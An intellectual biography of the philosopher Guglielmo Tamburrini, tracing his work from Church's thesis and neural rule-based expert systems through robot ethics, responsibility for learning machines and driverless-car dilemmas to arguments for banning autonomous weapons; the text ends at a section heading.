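# Guglielmo Tamburrini: from the logic of computation to robot ethics and arms control

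## Training in logic and early work on computation and AI, 1987 to 2005

Guglielmo Tamburrini is an Italian philosopher of science and technology whose work has moved from mathematical logic through artificial intelligence (AI) to robot ethics and arms control. He took his doctorate at Columbia University in New York in 1987 and has retired from a chair at the University of Naples Federico II, according to his biography on the website of Nexa, a research centre at the Polytechnic of Turin. He coordinated ETHICBOTS, the first European project in roboethics, which is the study of the moral questions raised by designing and using robots. As a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), he also works for limits on autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. He came to both subjects late. For most of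 the two decades before 2005, he worked on the more abstract question of what a procedure that follows fixed rules can do and what reason there is to rely on its result.

### Church's thesis and the dissertation

Long division needs no ingenuity, because anyone who follows the rules reaches the answer after finitely many steps. In 1936 the American logician Alonzo Church proposed an exact mathematical counterpart to this informal idea of calculation. According to Church's thesis, the functions a person could calculate by following fixed rules are exactly the recursive functions of mathematical logic, which can be built from a few trivial functions (such as adding one) by substitution, step-by-step recursion and open-ended search. Because the idea of calculating by fixed rules is informal, the thesis is not an ordinary theorem and needs a different kind of argument.

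Tamburrini examined those arguments in his dissertation, *Reflections on Mechanism* (1988). (This date comes from PhilPapers; his biographies, including one published by ISODARCO, a school on arms control, date the doctorate to 1987.) The thesis matters partly because the major negative results of twentieth-century logic depend on it. Kurt Gödel showed that certain formal systems of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statements. Extending this result to every formal system requires a definition of "formal system", and the natural definition is a system whose proofs can be checked by a mechanical procedure. The general theorem is therefore precise only if "mechanical" is precisely defined.

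The best-known argument for the thesis is Alan Turing's, also from 1936. Turing imagined a clerk computing with pencil and squared paper and asked what the clerk can do in a single step. The clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, because in an infinite stock some would be too alike to tell apart. The clerk also sees only a bounded number of squares at a glance and has only finitely many "states of mind". The next step depends only on the symbols in view and the present state of mind. Every step therefore consists of changing a symbol, shifting attention to nearby squares, and passing to a new state. A Turing machine, a simple device with a paper tape and a finite table of instructions, can reproduce all of this. A function is Turing computable if such a machine can work out its values step by step, and logicians soon proved that the Turing computable functions and the recursive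 functions are the same.

Tamburrini thought that two common attitudes had discouraged philosophers from looking closely at whether a mathematical definition fits the everyday idea of calculation. Some held that the classical arguments settle the question, and others that the everyday idea is too vague for anyone to judge. Against the first group, he claimed that all the classical arguments, including Turing's, have unconvincing aspects. Logicians often point out that several independent definitions of calculability pick out the same functions, but one could object that they might all miss the same cases. One could also question Turing's move from a two-dimensional sheet of paper to a one-dimensional tape, which he justifies with little more than a remark that the second dimension is not essential.

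He replied to the second group that some generalisations of Turing's work dispense with its unconvincing aspects and bring the mathematical characterisation closer to a "natural" one. A generalisation published in 1980 by Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, illustrates the benefit. Gandy considered any discrete machine instead of a clerk, including machines that change many of their parts at once. If the parts are limited in complexity and influences spread only locally, such a machine still computes only Turing computable functions. This conclusion no longer depends on tapes or on facts about human eyesight.

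The dissertation's remaining claim is that "effective" has meanings wider than "mechanically calculable", each with its own version of Church's thesis. A constructive mathematician, for instance, may count a function as effective if there is some way to prove what each value is, even if nobody has laid down all the rules beforehand. One can therefore accept the thesis for calculation by fixed rules but doubt it for constructive mathematics. Tamburrini noted that this matters for psychology, because theories that describe thinking as computation use the concept of effectiveness, and what they claim depends on which meaning they use.

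### What makes a theory of mind mechanistic

Tamburrini returned to psychology in a paper for the 1995 Florence congress of logic and philosophy of science, published in 1997. Philosophers were then debating whether the mind is a mechanism, often without agreeing on what the claim meant. He proposed that a theory in cognitive science counts as mechanistic only if Turing computable functions can express the laws linking its subjects' inputs to their outputs. Philosophie.ch's *Guglielmo Tamburrini* page also lists a 1991 article he wrote with Leen Spruit on reasoning and computation in Leibniz.

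Some theories fail this test. It is a theorem that no Turing machine can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. A psychological theory with a law that idealised reasoners always answer this question correctly would therefore not be mechanistic, even if it also described brain tissue. The physicist Roger Penrose was arguing in those years, from Gödel's theorem, that mathematical understanding goes beyond computation, and a theory based on his view would also fail. So would a theory whose laws used the extra power of Hava Siegelmann's neural networks, which can compute more than any Turing machine because their connection strengths are infinitely precise.

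The condition concerns only inputs and outputs, not the processes between them. A theory of stored symbols and a theory of interacting neurons can both meet it, and so can a table of stimuli and responses that explains nothing. The condition also does not imply that any mechanistic theory is true. Every function with finitely many inputs is Turing computable, because a machine can store the list of answers, so no finite record of what people do could show that their behaviour violates the condition. It constrains only laws that ignore limits on memory and lifespan and cover infinitely many possible inputs, so the dispute about mechanism is partly about which idealisations to accept.

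### If-then rules in neural networks

While writing about the nature of mechanisms, Tamburrini also helped to build AI systems. According to the affiliations in his papers, he was at the Institute of Cybernetics of Italy's National Research Council, in Arco Felice near Naples, in 1998. His main partner there was Ernesto Burattini. The *Guglielmo Tamburrini* page of dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists their joint work from 1992 on. AI had two traditions at the time. Expert systems stored a specialist's knowledge as explicit if-then rules, which a user could inspect. Neural networks consisted of many simple units that worked in parallel and usually learned their behaviour from data, and their answers were hard to explain. Burattini and Tamburrini, with Aldo Aiello, wanted to run the if-then rules of expert systems on neural networks.

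They set out the construction in their chapter *Neural networks and rule-based systems*, in *Fuzzy Logic and Expert Systems Applications* (Leondes, ed., 1998). Each unit stands for one statement and is either on (1) or off (0). At each time step, a unit adds up the weighted signals from the units that feed it and comes on if the total exceeds its threshold. To encode a rule with k conditions, they give every condition a weight of 1 and set the conclusion's threshold just below k.

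An invented medical rule, "if fever and rash, then suspect measles", has two conditions, so a threshold of 1.5 is enough. Fever alone gives a total of 1, which leaves the measles unit off, while fever and rash together give 2, which turns it on at the next tick. Since the units work in parallel, every rule whose conditions hold can act at once, and chains of rules run until nothing new follows.

Combining several rules takes more care. The chapter works through a small system in which "e and d" implies a, and "not-d and c" also implies a. If a single unit for a received all four signals and had a threshold just below 2, e and c together would switch it on, even though neither rule's conditions were both met. Aiello, Burattini and Tamburrini therefore used a separate unit for each rule and connected these to a common unit for a. They also added units that switch on when a statement and its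 negation are both active, and others that signal when the inference has finished.

Their test case was a diagnostic system for stomach and bowel diseases in children. The system starts from the signs that a doctor enters and identifies diseases that could explain them. It then works out which other signs would be expected with those diseases and asks the doctor about them. It uses a ranking of evidence taken from medical experts, in which a test result that points to one disease counts most and an item of medical history common to several diseases counts least.

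The designer sets the weights in these systems, whereas neural networks in today's usual sense learn them from large amounts of data. For this reason, Burattini, Pasconcino and Tamburrini (1995) declined to call their system "connectionist" in *A chunking mechanism in a neural system for the parallel processing*, a related paper on storing shortcuts so that the system need not derive the same conclusion twice. The chapter also notes that such systems remain brittle, much as ordinary expert systems do. Their advantages are speed, given suitable hardware, and an account of each conclusion. Aiello, Burattini and Tamburrini (1995), in *Purely neural, rule‐based diagnostic systems. I. Production rules*, pointed out that because most units have a definite meaning, the system can show the user the rules that led to its diagnosis. These explanations are easy to produce because somebody has written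 the knowledge in by hand, so the method does not carry over to networks that find their own features.

With Massimo De Gregorio, Burattini and Tamburrini then implemented the rules on programmable chips, as a 2000 paper describes. Burattini, Datteri and Tamburrini applied the method to robots in *Neuro-symbolic programs for robots*, presented at a workshop whose proceedings were edited by d'Avila Garcez, Elman and Hitzler (2005). In one example, a vehicle drives forward if it detects light, unless its bumper has hit something. The light has a weight of 1, the bumper a weight of −1, and the motor a threshold just below 1. Light alone therefore starts the motor, but light and a collision add up to 0, and the motor stops. A statement and its negation have separate units, and when both are off, the statement is undecided. In light, the vehicle moves whether the bumper reports no collision or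 reports nothing. Robots often have to act without information, and with this method the designer has to choose, for each rule, what the robot does in that case.

### Learning from examples

Edoardo Datteri was then at the philosophy department of the University of Pisa. Tamburrini gave the same affiliation in a 2005 journal article. For the workshop paper of that August, the table of contents lists him at Pisa, but the paper's first page lists him at Naples Federico II. He and Datteri wrote the journal article with the logician Hykel Hosni. It is about machines that do learn and what their success proves.

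An inductive inference goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. For example, every patient so far with this rash had measles, so the next one will too. Philosophers have long asked what justifies believing the conclusion. Karl Popper answered that nothing does, and that science can manage without induction by proposing hypotheses and discarding those that fail. In 1996 the philosopher Donald Gillies argued that programs that learn rules from data had made Popper's position untenable. Datteri, Hosni and Tamburrini (2005) disagreed in *Machine Learning from Examples*. They did not deny that the programs work, but argued that the programs supply no justification for expecting them to go on working.

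Their first case is a robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles. Its movement is the sum of three tendencies: heading for the goal, avoiding obstacles and wandering at random. It learns by adjusting their strengths as it goes. When it is making no progress and senses obstacles all round, the right adjustment depends on the terrain. A setting called "ballooning" makes it keep further from obstacles and wander more, which gets it round a dense cluster. In a field of evenly spaced obstacles with narrow gaps, ballooning fails because every gap lies inside the zone the robot avoids, and it needs the opposite setting, "squeezing". Whoever picks the setting has therefore already made an assumption about the terrain, although the designers had described the robot as assuming no knowledge of the world. How well the robot learns depends on how well that assumption fits the terrain.

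The second case is ID3, Ross Quinlan's program for learning decision trees, on which Gillies had relied. From a set of examples labelled yes or no, ID3 builds a sequence of questions that sorts them correctly. It first tests the feature that best separates the yeses from the noes, and it stops as soon as the tree fits the examples, so it favours short trees. Both preferences come from the program rather than the data, and they can mislead. If an irrelevant feature happens to separate the examples well, ID3 puts it near the top of the tree, and the tree overfits, meaning that it fits the examples better than it fits other cases. Datteri and colleagues cite a study of five learning tasks with noisy data, in which overfitting reduced the accuracy of ID3's trees by 10 to 25 per cent on most of the tasks.

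A calculation that is not in the article shows how little the examples alone determine. If ten yes-or-no features describe each case, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible cases. A classifier labels each of them yes or no, so there are 2^1,024 possible classifiers. A hundred different labelled examples fix a hundred of the labels and leave the other 924 free, so 2^924 classifiers fit every example perfectly. For any case outside the hundred, exactly half of these classifiers give the label yes and half give no, so a program that gives one answer must rely on something other than the examples.

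Datteri and colleagues consider the obvious remedies, starting with better data. A larger sample may bring in more noise and more coincidences, so the sample needs to be representative. But people who are good at choosing representative examples often cannot explain how they do it, and programs that learn from examples are most attractive in just those fields. Another remedy is to hold back a second set of examples and cut off the branches of the tree that do not help with it. This helps only if the second set is more representative than the first, which is again a conjecture. Relying on the program's good record also fails to solve the problem, because it means inferring future success from past success, which is the kind of inference in question.

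Datteri and colleagues instead describe the program as using ordinary deduction, with no special inductive step. The label it gives a new case follows from the labelled examples, the case itself and the program's built-in assumptions, once those assumptions are stated explicitly. If the label turns out wrong, at least one of the assumptions or examples must be rejected. ID3 cannot make that revision itself, but a fully autonomous learner would have to.

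In deduction, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. The article uses a construction by the logician David Makinson to show how an agent can still withdraw conclusions while each step of its reasoning remains deductive. Let K be the agent's background assumptions and Δ what it has learned on the spot. If the two conflict, the agent considers every part of K that is consistent with Δ and to which nothing more from K can be added without conflict. It accepts only what follows from Δ together with each of these parts, taken separately. A robot that assumes its surroundings are cluttered and then perceives open ground drops that assumption and whatever depended on it, and keeps the rest.

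The redescription alone need not impress an inductivist much. For any program with definite outputs, one can find some set of statements B from which those outputs follow, so the existence of B tells us little about how learning works. The problem of induction then becomes the question of why anyone should believe B. Datteri and colleagues would accept that this question remains, since they treat B as a conjecture to keep for as long as it does well. The article's negative argument is stronger. Some theorems guarantee a learner's accuracy, but the standard ones assume that future cases come from the same source as the training examples, and we cannot establish that from the examples. The much more powerful learning systems built since 2005 do not change this argument, because their record is also one of past performance.

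### Wiener's objection to learning machines in war

Such an assumption is tolerable in a laboratory program that sorts examples, where mistakes can be corrected. *Intelligent machines and warfare* (Cordeschi and Tamburrini 2005) looked at a setting where they may kill people. Roberto Cordeschi was a historian of cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and communication in animals and machines. The paper, which goes back to a conference in Pavia in June 2004, begins with history. When the first self-directing robots appeared, biologists saw them as working models of tropisms, the automatic movements of animals towards or away from a stimulus such as light. Already during the First World War, engineers saw in them the makings of an "intelligent" torpedo. In the Second World War, pioneers of cybernetics helped to develop weapons that seek their targets.

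Norbert Wiener, one of the founders of the field, broke with this collaboration after the war. Cordeschi and Tamburrini were interested in how he argued for his dissent. He based his case against the military use of learning machines on an assessment of what machine learning can and cannot deliver, so his moral conclusion rested on a point in the theory of knowledge. A well-known version of the argument appears in an article he published in *Science* in 1960. A machine that learns to fight by playing war games learns to win by the rules of the game. If those rules do not match what its owners want, it may win by the rules and sacrifice everything they care about.

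Cordeschi and Tamburrini strengthened the link with an analysis of present-day learning from examples, the subject of the article with Datteri and Hosni. They extended it by considering *ceteris paribus* conditions, the "other things being equal" clauses attached to models of adaptive behaviour. A model of a robot's behaviour holds as long as background conditions stay the same, and usually nobody can list all of those conditions. For example, a program may have learned to tell military from civilian vehicles using pictures taken in one country in summer. Whether it can do so elsewhere, in snow, against an enemy trying to fool it, depends on assumptions like those behind ID3's use of examples, which the enemy has every reason to make false.

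This argument is about reliability, and its strength depends on the weapon. If engineers wrote the targeting rules by hand, the part about training data does not apply, but the part about background conditions still does. Someone could also reply that soldiers misjudge unfamiliar surroundings too, and that the fair comparison is between their error rate and the weapon's. On Cordeschi and Tamburrini's premises, this reply is weak because an error rate measured in tests is one more sample, and it is risky to assume that other things are equal on a battlefield.

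## The move into robot ethics at Naples, 2005 to 2020

From 2005 Tamburrini worked more and more on who is responsible for the damage done by machines that learn from examples once they work in people's homes. He kept drawing on his earlier writing about whether anybody can rely on such machines, which is a question about knowledge.

Tamburrini moved into robot ethics at the University of Naples Federico II, where he worked among scientists and engineers. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) lists him in the department of physical sciences, as does the university's archive record of a chapter from 2009. By 2020 he was in the department of electrical engineering and information technology, which he gave as the reason he was a slightly unusual philosopher in an interview with Oldani (2020), *Quale etica per le macchine?*. His course there, "Mente e Macchine"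 ("Mind and Machines"), taught future computer scientists and automation engineers about the ethical and social implications of robotics and AI. He had not given up logic, since the department's page on him also lists a course in logic for computer science. He spent 2009–10 as a visiting scholar at the Centre for Interdisciplinary Research in Bielefeld, Germany. In 2014 the regional parliament of Tuscany awarded him its Giulio Preti prize for his research and teaching on the ethics of information technology and robotics.

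### ETHICBOTS

The European Commission funded ETHICBOTS from 2005 to 2008 under its Sixth Framework Programme for research. The project was a coordination action, so the money paid for bringing researchers together rather than for new experiments. Biographies of Tamburrini, such as ISODARCO's, say it was the first of its kind in Europe. In *ETHICBOTS*, Tamburrini (2005) planned to survey the new technologies, pick out cases, use them to analyse the moral issues, and send warnings and opinions to the European Union.

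CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, describes a group drawn from AI, robotics, anthropology, psychology, cognitive science and philosophy. They studied three ways of joining people to machines: software agents, robots that share our surroundings, and devices that enter the body. Tamburrini gave an example of each in a 2007 article for Athenet, the magazine of the University of Pisa.

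His example of a software agent was a teaching assistant under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It was meant to guess from a student's sweating, pupils, posture and pressure on the mouse whether the student was interested, distracted or discouraged, and to adjust the lesson. Somebody could also use the system, without the student's knowledge, to build an emotional profile of the student and use it to sell things. His example of a robot was a helper for an elderly person living alone, and his examples of bodily devices were brain-machine interfaces.

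The project's list of ethical issues included human identity and integrity, discrimination, the accountability of autonomous systems and emotional bonds between people and machines. It also included responsibility for "(possibly unintended) warfare applications", so military uses of civilian research were on Tamburrini's agenda about seven years before he took up autonomous weapons in earnest. ETHICBOTS aimed to shift attention from restricting research to encouraging and guiding responsible research, a milder goal than the legal limits he later campaigned for.

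The project's fifth report, *Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies* (Weber, Capurro and colleagues, 2008), had ten authors, including Tamburrini, Datteri, the Stuttgart philosopher Rafael Capurro and the roboticist Cecilia Laschi. By then, Tamburrini had examined one case, robots that learn, with Dante Marino, an administrative officer at a school in Naples.

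### Who answers for a robot that learns

A household robot has to learn as it works because nobody can give it a full description of the flat where it will be used. Its buyer would like the manual to guarantee how it will behave under normal conditions. Marino and Tamburrini asked whether a manufacturer could honestly give such a guarantee and, if not, who should be responsible when the robot causes damage.

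The most promising basis for a guarantee is the theory of PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". A program receives randomly drawn examples and has to find a rule that fits other cases from the same source. The task is PAC-learnable if some program can, for any ε and δ greater than zero, find with probability at least 1 − δ a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of cases. The program must also run in reasonable time, meaning time that grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

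Marino and Tamburrini doubted that this would help the manufacturer much. They wrote that some simple-looking tasks are provably not PAC-learnable, and gave the example of rules that join two lists of conditions by "or", such as "(A and B) or (C and D)". This example is weaker than it looks, because the theorem behind it covers only programs that must give their answer in the same form. A program that may use another form can learn these rules efficiently. The theorem, which Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant published in 1988, also depends on an unproved, though widely believed, assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

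Their other doubts do not depend on that theorem. The theory assumes that every training example is labelled correctly, and that the rules the program can choose from include a good approximation to the right one. The second assumption is hard to check for a task such as recognising tigers in pictures, because nobody can write down the right rule. The theory also limits how often the robot errs but not how badly. A robot that makes 1,000 decisions a day and errs on 1 per cent of them makes about ten mistakes a day, and the guarantee does not rule out that one of them is pouring bleach into a drinking glass.

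In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued from such limits that nobody is responsible for the damage a learning robot causes. Programmers, manufacturers and users cannot predict what the robot will do, he reasoned, so none of them fully controls it, and a person can be responsible only for what he or she controls. He concluded that there is a "responsibility gap" that traditional concepts cannot close.

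Marino and Tamburrini accepted that prediction is limited but denied that the gap follows. They replied that control may be a condition for moral blame, but the law has long held people liable without it. Parents sometimes have to pay for what their children break, and pet owners and factory owners can be liable in a similar way. The old maxim *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, that whoever takes the profits should also take the losses, justifies charging producers. A society that wants learning robots therefore has to decide which damage it will tolerate and how to share out the compensation, and it can do this without tracing each accident to a culprit. Marino and Tamburrini wanted roboticists and computer scientists to help draft the rules because they understand the risks. They wanted other groups involved too, because questions such as who benefits from the robots and who can afford them are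 not technical.

This answer deals with compensation better than with blame. If the robot knocks an old man over and breaks his hip, the manufacturer pays, but on Matthias's premises nobody has done anything wrong. People may accept that for household accidents, much as they accept insurance against storms. It is harder to accept where the law is supposed to punish as well as compensate, as with war crimes. One can, however, narrow the moral gap by looking at the earlier decision to sell the robot. The manufacturer controls that decision, even though it does not control what the robot later does, and selling a machine that one knows to be unpredictable can be reckless. Marino and Tamburrini left room for this reply when they noted that much depends on how one interprets "control".

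The two returned to the subject with a third author in Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), *Learning robots interacting with humans*. Tamburrini (2009), *Robot ethics*, presented the approach in more general terms and held that the philosophy of science has a distinctive part to play in the ethics of robots. How much autonomy a robot should have and who is responsible for what it does depend partly on how well our models capture the way it learns and interacts with its surroundings.

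In his article for Athenet, Tamburrini also discussed another obstacle to prediction besides learning. Engineers use formal verification to try to prove that every possible run of a program meets some requirement. But many robots are "hybrid" systems, in which the separate steps of a program steer a continuous movement. There is no general method of checking whether such a robot will stay within given limits of space and time, although engineers can still find proofs for particular robots. This result is related to the theorems of Turing and Church, which he had worked on at the start of his career. He thought that when makers cannot predict precisely what a machine will do, they have all the more reason to weigh its drawbacks against its benefits before anyone uses it. But he added that some moral views forbid certain acts, such as killing the innocent, whatever the benefits.

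### Surgeons, patients and brain signals

Tamburrini's 2009 chapter appeared in a collection edited by Capurro and Michael Nagenborg. The table of contents in Capurro (2009), *Ethics and Robotics*, also lists a chapter on health-care robotics by Datteri and Tamburrini. The Naples roboticist Bruno Siciliano and his team had built RoDyMan, a pizza-making robot that can handle soft dough. Tamburrini told Oldani that a surgical robot could use the same skill on organs and tissue, for example to stitch a wound by itself. Stitching is attractive to automate because it is dull and repetitive, but a wrong movement could injure the patient. The surgeon gains little from the robot if they have to watch every stitch, but may notice a mistake too late if they look away. In 2020, Tamburrini said, operating theatres did not yet delegate anything to autonomous robots, though he expected that they might.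 *Ethics and robotics in the fourth industrial revolution* (Siciliano and Tamburrini, 2019) has a section on surgical robots and human responsibility.

He also wrote about brain-computer interfaces for several years. Some of these devices turn brain signals into commands for an artificial limb or a moving robot. Others send signals into the nervous system, for instance to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. The University of Naples Federico II's *Tamburrini, Guglielmo* page lists a chapter he wrote with Donatella Mattia on the ethics of interfaces for motor control, in the *Handbook of Neuroethics* (2015).

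Interfaces that read brain signals raise the same problem as learning robots, because engineers have to train them to recognise the signals. Suppose a paralysed woman steers a wheelchair this way and it runs into a passer-by. She may have meant to go there, or the program may have misread her signals, and a witness cannot tell which. Even a record of the signals may not settle the matter, because the doubt is about how to interpret them.

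Interfaces that change how the brain works raise a different difficulty, which Tamburrini described in Athenet. We hold people responsible for past actions on the assumption that they are still the same person, which may no longer hold if a device alters their mental functions. Philosophers disagree about what keeps a person the same over time. An implant changes little if what matters is the continued existence of the same body and brain, but if continuity of memory and character matters instead, a large enough change might mean that a court is judging someone other than the person who acted. Tamburrini did not choose between these views in the article, but he pointed out that the choice has legal as well as philosophical consequences.

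### Cyclists, helmets and *Etica delle macchine*

Tamburrini brought much of this work together in *Etica delle macchine* ("The Ethics of Machines", 2020), a short book that grew partly out of discussions with his engineering students. It is mostly about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which he chose because they turn a program's decision into physical action so fast that people have little or no time to correct a mistake. Schiaffonati (2022), a philosopher at the Polytechnic of Milan, explains in her review, *Guglielmo Tamburrini, Etica delle macchine*, that he analysed autonomy by asking for which tasks a machine is autonomous, where, and from whom. A car may steer itself in a reserved lane but not in a city centre. If it needs no driver but depends on satellites, roadside sensors and other cars, the autonomy belongs to the whole network rather than to the car.

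Tamburrini thinks that ascribing moral responsibility to existing machines is a category mistake, so the moral questions are for the people who design, sell and use them. He told Oldani that ethics often proceeds by studying cases closely, in the hope of finding guidance for others, rather than by theorems and proofs. In one chapter, a car company's project leader, Valeria, discusses with her team how their driverless car should behave. They consider both deontological reasons, which come from duties and rights, and consequentialist reasons, which come from the expected results.

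Oldani's article opens with a case of this kind. A driverless car is taking a mother and her small child to nursery school when two cyclists appear at a crossing. The car cannot brake in time, and it will not swerve into a wall because the mother has set it to protect her child above all. It has to hit one of the cyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet, as the highway code in the example requires.

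A simple count of consequences favours hitting the cyclist with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that such a collision kills 20 per cent of cyclists with helmets and 50 per cent of those without. In 100 such accidents, always hitting the helmeted cyclist would kill 20 people, always hitting the other would kill 50, and choosing at random would kill 35. But a duty of fairness counts against always hitting the helmeted cyclist, because the car would single out somebody for obeying the law.

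But a manufacturer chooses a rule for thousands of cars, and people will adapt to it. If driverless cars always hit cyclists with helmets, cyclists will stop wearing them, according to the article. On the invented numbers, each collision would then have a 50 per cent chance of killing the cyclist, which is a higher risk than if the car chose at random and one of the two cyclists still wore a helmet. More cyclists would also die in ordinary falls. So somebody who cares only about consequences has a reason to reject the rule that seemed best in the single case.

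The strength of this reason depends on a guess about whether cyclists would stop wearing helmets. Accidents in which a car must choose between two cyclists are presumably rare, and a well-informed cyclist would keep wearing a helmet for protection in all the others. If most cyclists did so, hitting the helmeted one would again save more lives, though the objection from fairness would remain. The opposite rule, hitting the cyclist without a helmet, would expose people to a high risk of death for a minor offence.

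Other cases in the interview also concern what happens when a choice becomes widespread. If every car is programmed to put its passengers first, a driver who would rather crash than kill a pedestrian can no longer make that sacrifice. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires, and Tamburrini thought it worth asking whether we want a world without room for them. He also noted that driverless cars may pollute less per kilometre but draw commuters away from public transport. If emissions per kilometre fell by 20 per cent and people drove 30 per cent further, total emissions would rise by 4 per cent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

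Tamburrini did not try to reduce duties and consequences to a single principle. He thought decision-makers choose better when they consider all the competing principles, and that good policies often combine them. Schiaffonati mentions his example of the 2017 guidelines for driverless cars by a German government ethics commission. The commission prohibited cars from choosing victims by age, sex or physical condition, which is a deontological rule, but allowed programming that reduces the total number of injuries. The guidelines do not clearly settle the case of the cyclists, since wearing a helmet is not a personal characteristic like age or sex.

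Schiaffonati judged the book favourably and considered it the first systematic Italian treatment of machines that act too fast for people to intervene. She valued its balance between cases and theory, and how it based moral claims on what the technology can do and then drew political conclusions from them. She acknowledged that reasoning by cases cannot guarantee a single consistent set of moral instructions, but saw this as a feature of ethics rather than a fault of the book.

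Schiaffonati's one suggestion for improvement concerned informed human control. Tamburrini wanted people to be able to understand and correct what learning systems do. She would have liked him to consider systems that perform better than people but that nobody can explain. For example, a surgical robot might lose half as many patients as human surgeons do, but no surgeon could follow its reasons well enough to overrule it sensibly. A hospital that insisted on informed control would then have to accept more deaths.

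## Autonomous weapons, ICRAC and the work with Daniele Amoroso, from 2012

Tamburrini had argued for human control of weapons for several years before he wrote *Etica delle macchine*. He joined ICRAC in 2012, according to the biographical note accompanying his *Autonomia delle macchine intelligenti e autonomia dell'uomo*. ICRAC is a non-governmental organisation whose members include roboticists, lawyers and specialists in international security. Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow founded it in Sheffield in September 2009. Their *Mission Statement* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2009) called for talks on arms control for military robots, including a ban on armed autonomous systems, on the grounds that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people.

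On 16 April 2015, Tamburrini spoke for ICRAC in Geneva at a meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In the *ICRAC statement on Overarching issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting* (Tamburrini, 2015), he said that no autonomous weapon based on current or foreseeable technology could follow the laws of war as well as an experienced commander. He added that such weapons would endanger global security even if they came to follow those laws.

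Tamburrini (2016), in *On banning autonomous weapons systems*, considered both a moratorium and a permanent ban. He argued that the shortcomings of robots justify a moratorium, and that commanders have a duty to refuse to deploy autonomous weapons until the risk of unlawful attacks is low enough. He also criticised military experts who blur the difference between what research will soon deliver and its distant goals, because citizens may then believe that law-abiding robot weapons are close. A moratorium ends when the technology is good enough, so a permanent ban needs reasons that better engineering would not remove.

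Tamburrini developed those reasons further with Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer at the University of Cagliari and a fellow member of ICRAC. According to his ICRAC profile, Amoroso received his doctorate in 2011 and has written on human rights, state responsibility and the relation between national and international law. Judging by their separate publications, Tamburrini brought an understanding of how far a robot's behaviour can be predicted to their joint work, and Amoroso brought knowledge of which moral claims already had legal force.

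### The case against autonomy in weapons

*The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) first defines which weapons are autonomous. The British defence ministry counted a system as autonomous only if it understood "higher level intent", which no existing weapon does, so under its definition the debate concerned the distant future. The US Department of Defense required only that a weapon, once activated, select and engage targets by itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini adopted the American condition as a precaution. It covers several weapons already in service, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets.

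Three of their arguments are deontological because they rest on the duties of soldiers and the rights of victims. One concerns the laws of war. Soldiers must distinguish civilians and wounded or surrendering enemies from people they may attack. They must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must take all feasible precautions. To meet these requirements, a machine would have to do things like recognise a gesture of surrender in poor light or work out whether a civilian has joined the fighting.

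To show how much judgement proportionality takes, Amoroso and Tamburrini imagine a commander who considers an attack lawful but calls it off because killing civilians would destroy the soldiers' morale. The example shows that commanders use knowledge that machines lack, but not that a machine would break the law, since the attack is lawful. Amoroso and Tamburrini also concede that machines may one day comply with the laws of war, so this argument supports a moratorium, not a permanent ban.

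Their next argument is about responsibility. They imagine an autonomous aircraft that mistakes civilian buildings of a certain appearance for military ones in 5 per cent of cases. The manufacturer falsifies the figure it gives customers to 0.5 per cent. The defence secretary passes on only a vague warning, a commander interprets it loosely, and the aircraft bombs a hospital. Everybody involved has done something wrong, but it would be unfair to convict any of them of a war crime.

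The story does not show a problem peculiar to autonomy, because an ordinary missile with a falsified test report could lead to the same result. Their other point does show such a problem, because if nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do, a court may be unable to find the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires, even when everyone involved was honest.

With Marino, Tamburrini had responded to a similar worry about household robots by proposing that producers pay for damage regardless of fault. He and Amoroso reject the equivalent for war, which would require the state that deployed the weapon to pay. They argue that compensation does not replace punishment, and quote the Nuremberg tribunal's remark that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

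The remaining deontological argument concerns human dignity and has two versions. Asaro held that killing is arbitrary unless somebody who appreciates the value of a life has made a considered decision to take it. Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued that victims have a right not to be placed where they cannot appeal to another person's humanity. Better technology would not weaken either version. But Heyns's version seems to rule out long-range artillery too, because the victims of shelling cannot appeal to anyone. Asaro's version avoids this difficulty, since a gunner has at least decided to fire.

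Amoroso and Tamburrini argue on consequentialist grounds that autonomous weapons threaten peace. Defenders of these weapons expect them to aim better than soldiers and to fire less readily, because a robot has no fear for its life. This forecast covers only the battlefield and depends on everything else staying the same, the kind of assumption Tamburrini had criticised with Cordeschi. He and Amoroso expect an arms race, a faster pace of battle and sales to repressive governments. They also expect more wars, because voters and parliaments restrain governments partly out of fear for their own soldiers. They note that the American and British governments gave up plans to attack Syria in 2013, apparently because of opposition at home. They conclude that these harms outweigh the lives saved in battle, but do not estimate either.

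These arguments cover different weapons. The arguments from responsibility and dignity do not apply when a swarm of drones destroys an empty power station. The argument about peace does not apply to a robot that kills people without destabilising anything, and if such a robot saved lives overall, a consequentialist might welcome it. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore proposed two rules. Under the priority rule, no expected benefit can override a deontological reason that applies. If none applies, the default rule is to judge the weapon by its consequences. An underwater drone that tracks submarines carrying nuclear missiles kills nobody, but it could undermine deterrence, and under the default rule that counts against it.

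Tamburrini had already presented both rules in January 2017 in *Ethical and legal reasons for banning Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a lecture for ISODARCO, where he justified the priority rule by the founding values of international law. The joint article gives the rule a more exact legal basis in *jus cogens*, the small set of norms that states may not set aside even by treaty. Amoroso and Tamburrini take it as "relatively unproblematic" that the basic principles behind their deontological arguments belong to this set. That is plausible for the ban on attacking civilians, but much less clear for a right not to be killed by a machine, which many governments do not recognise. The priority rule therefore has its firmest legal basis in the argument about attacks on civilians, which better technology could one day answer.

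### From a slogan to a model of control

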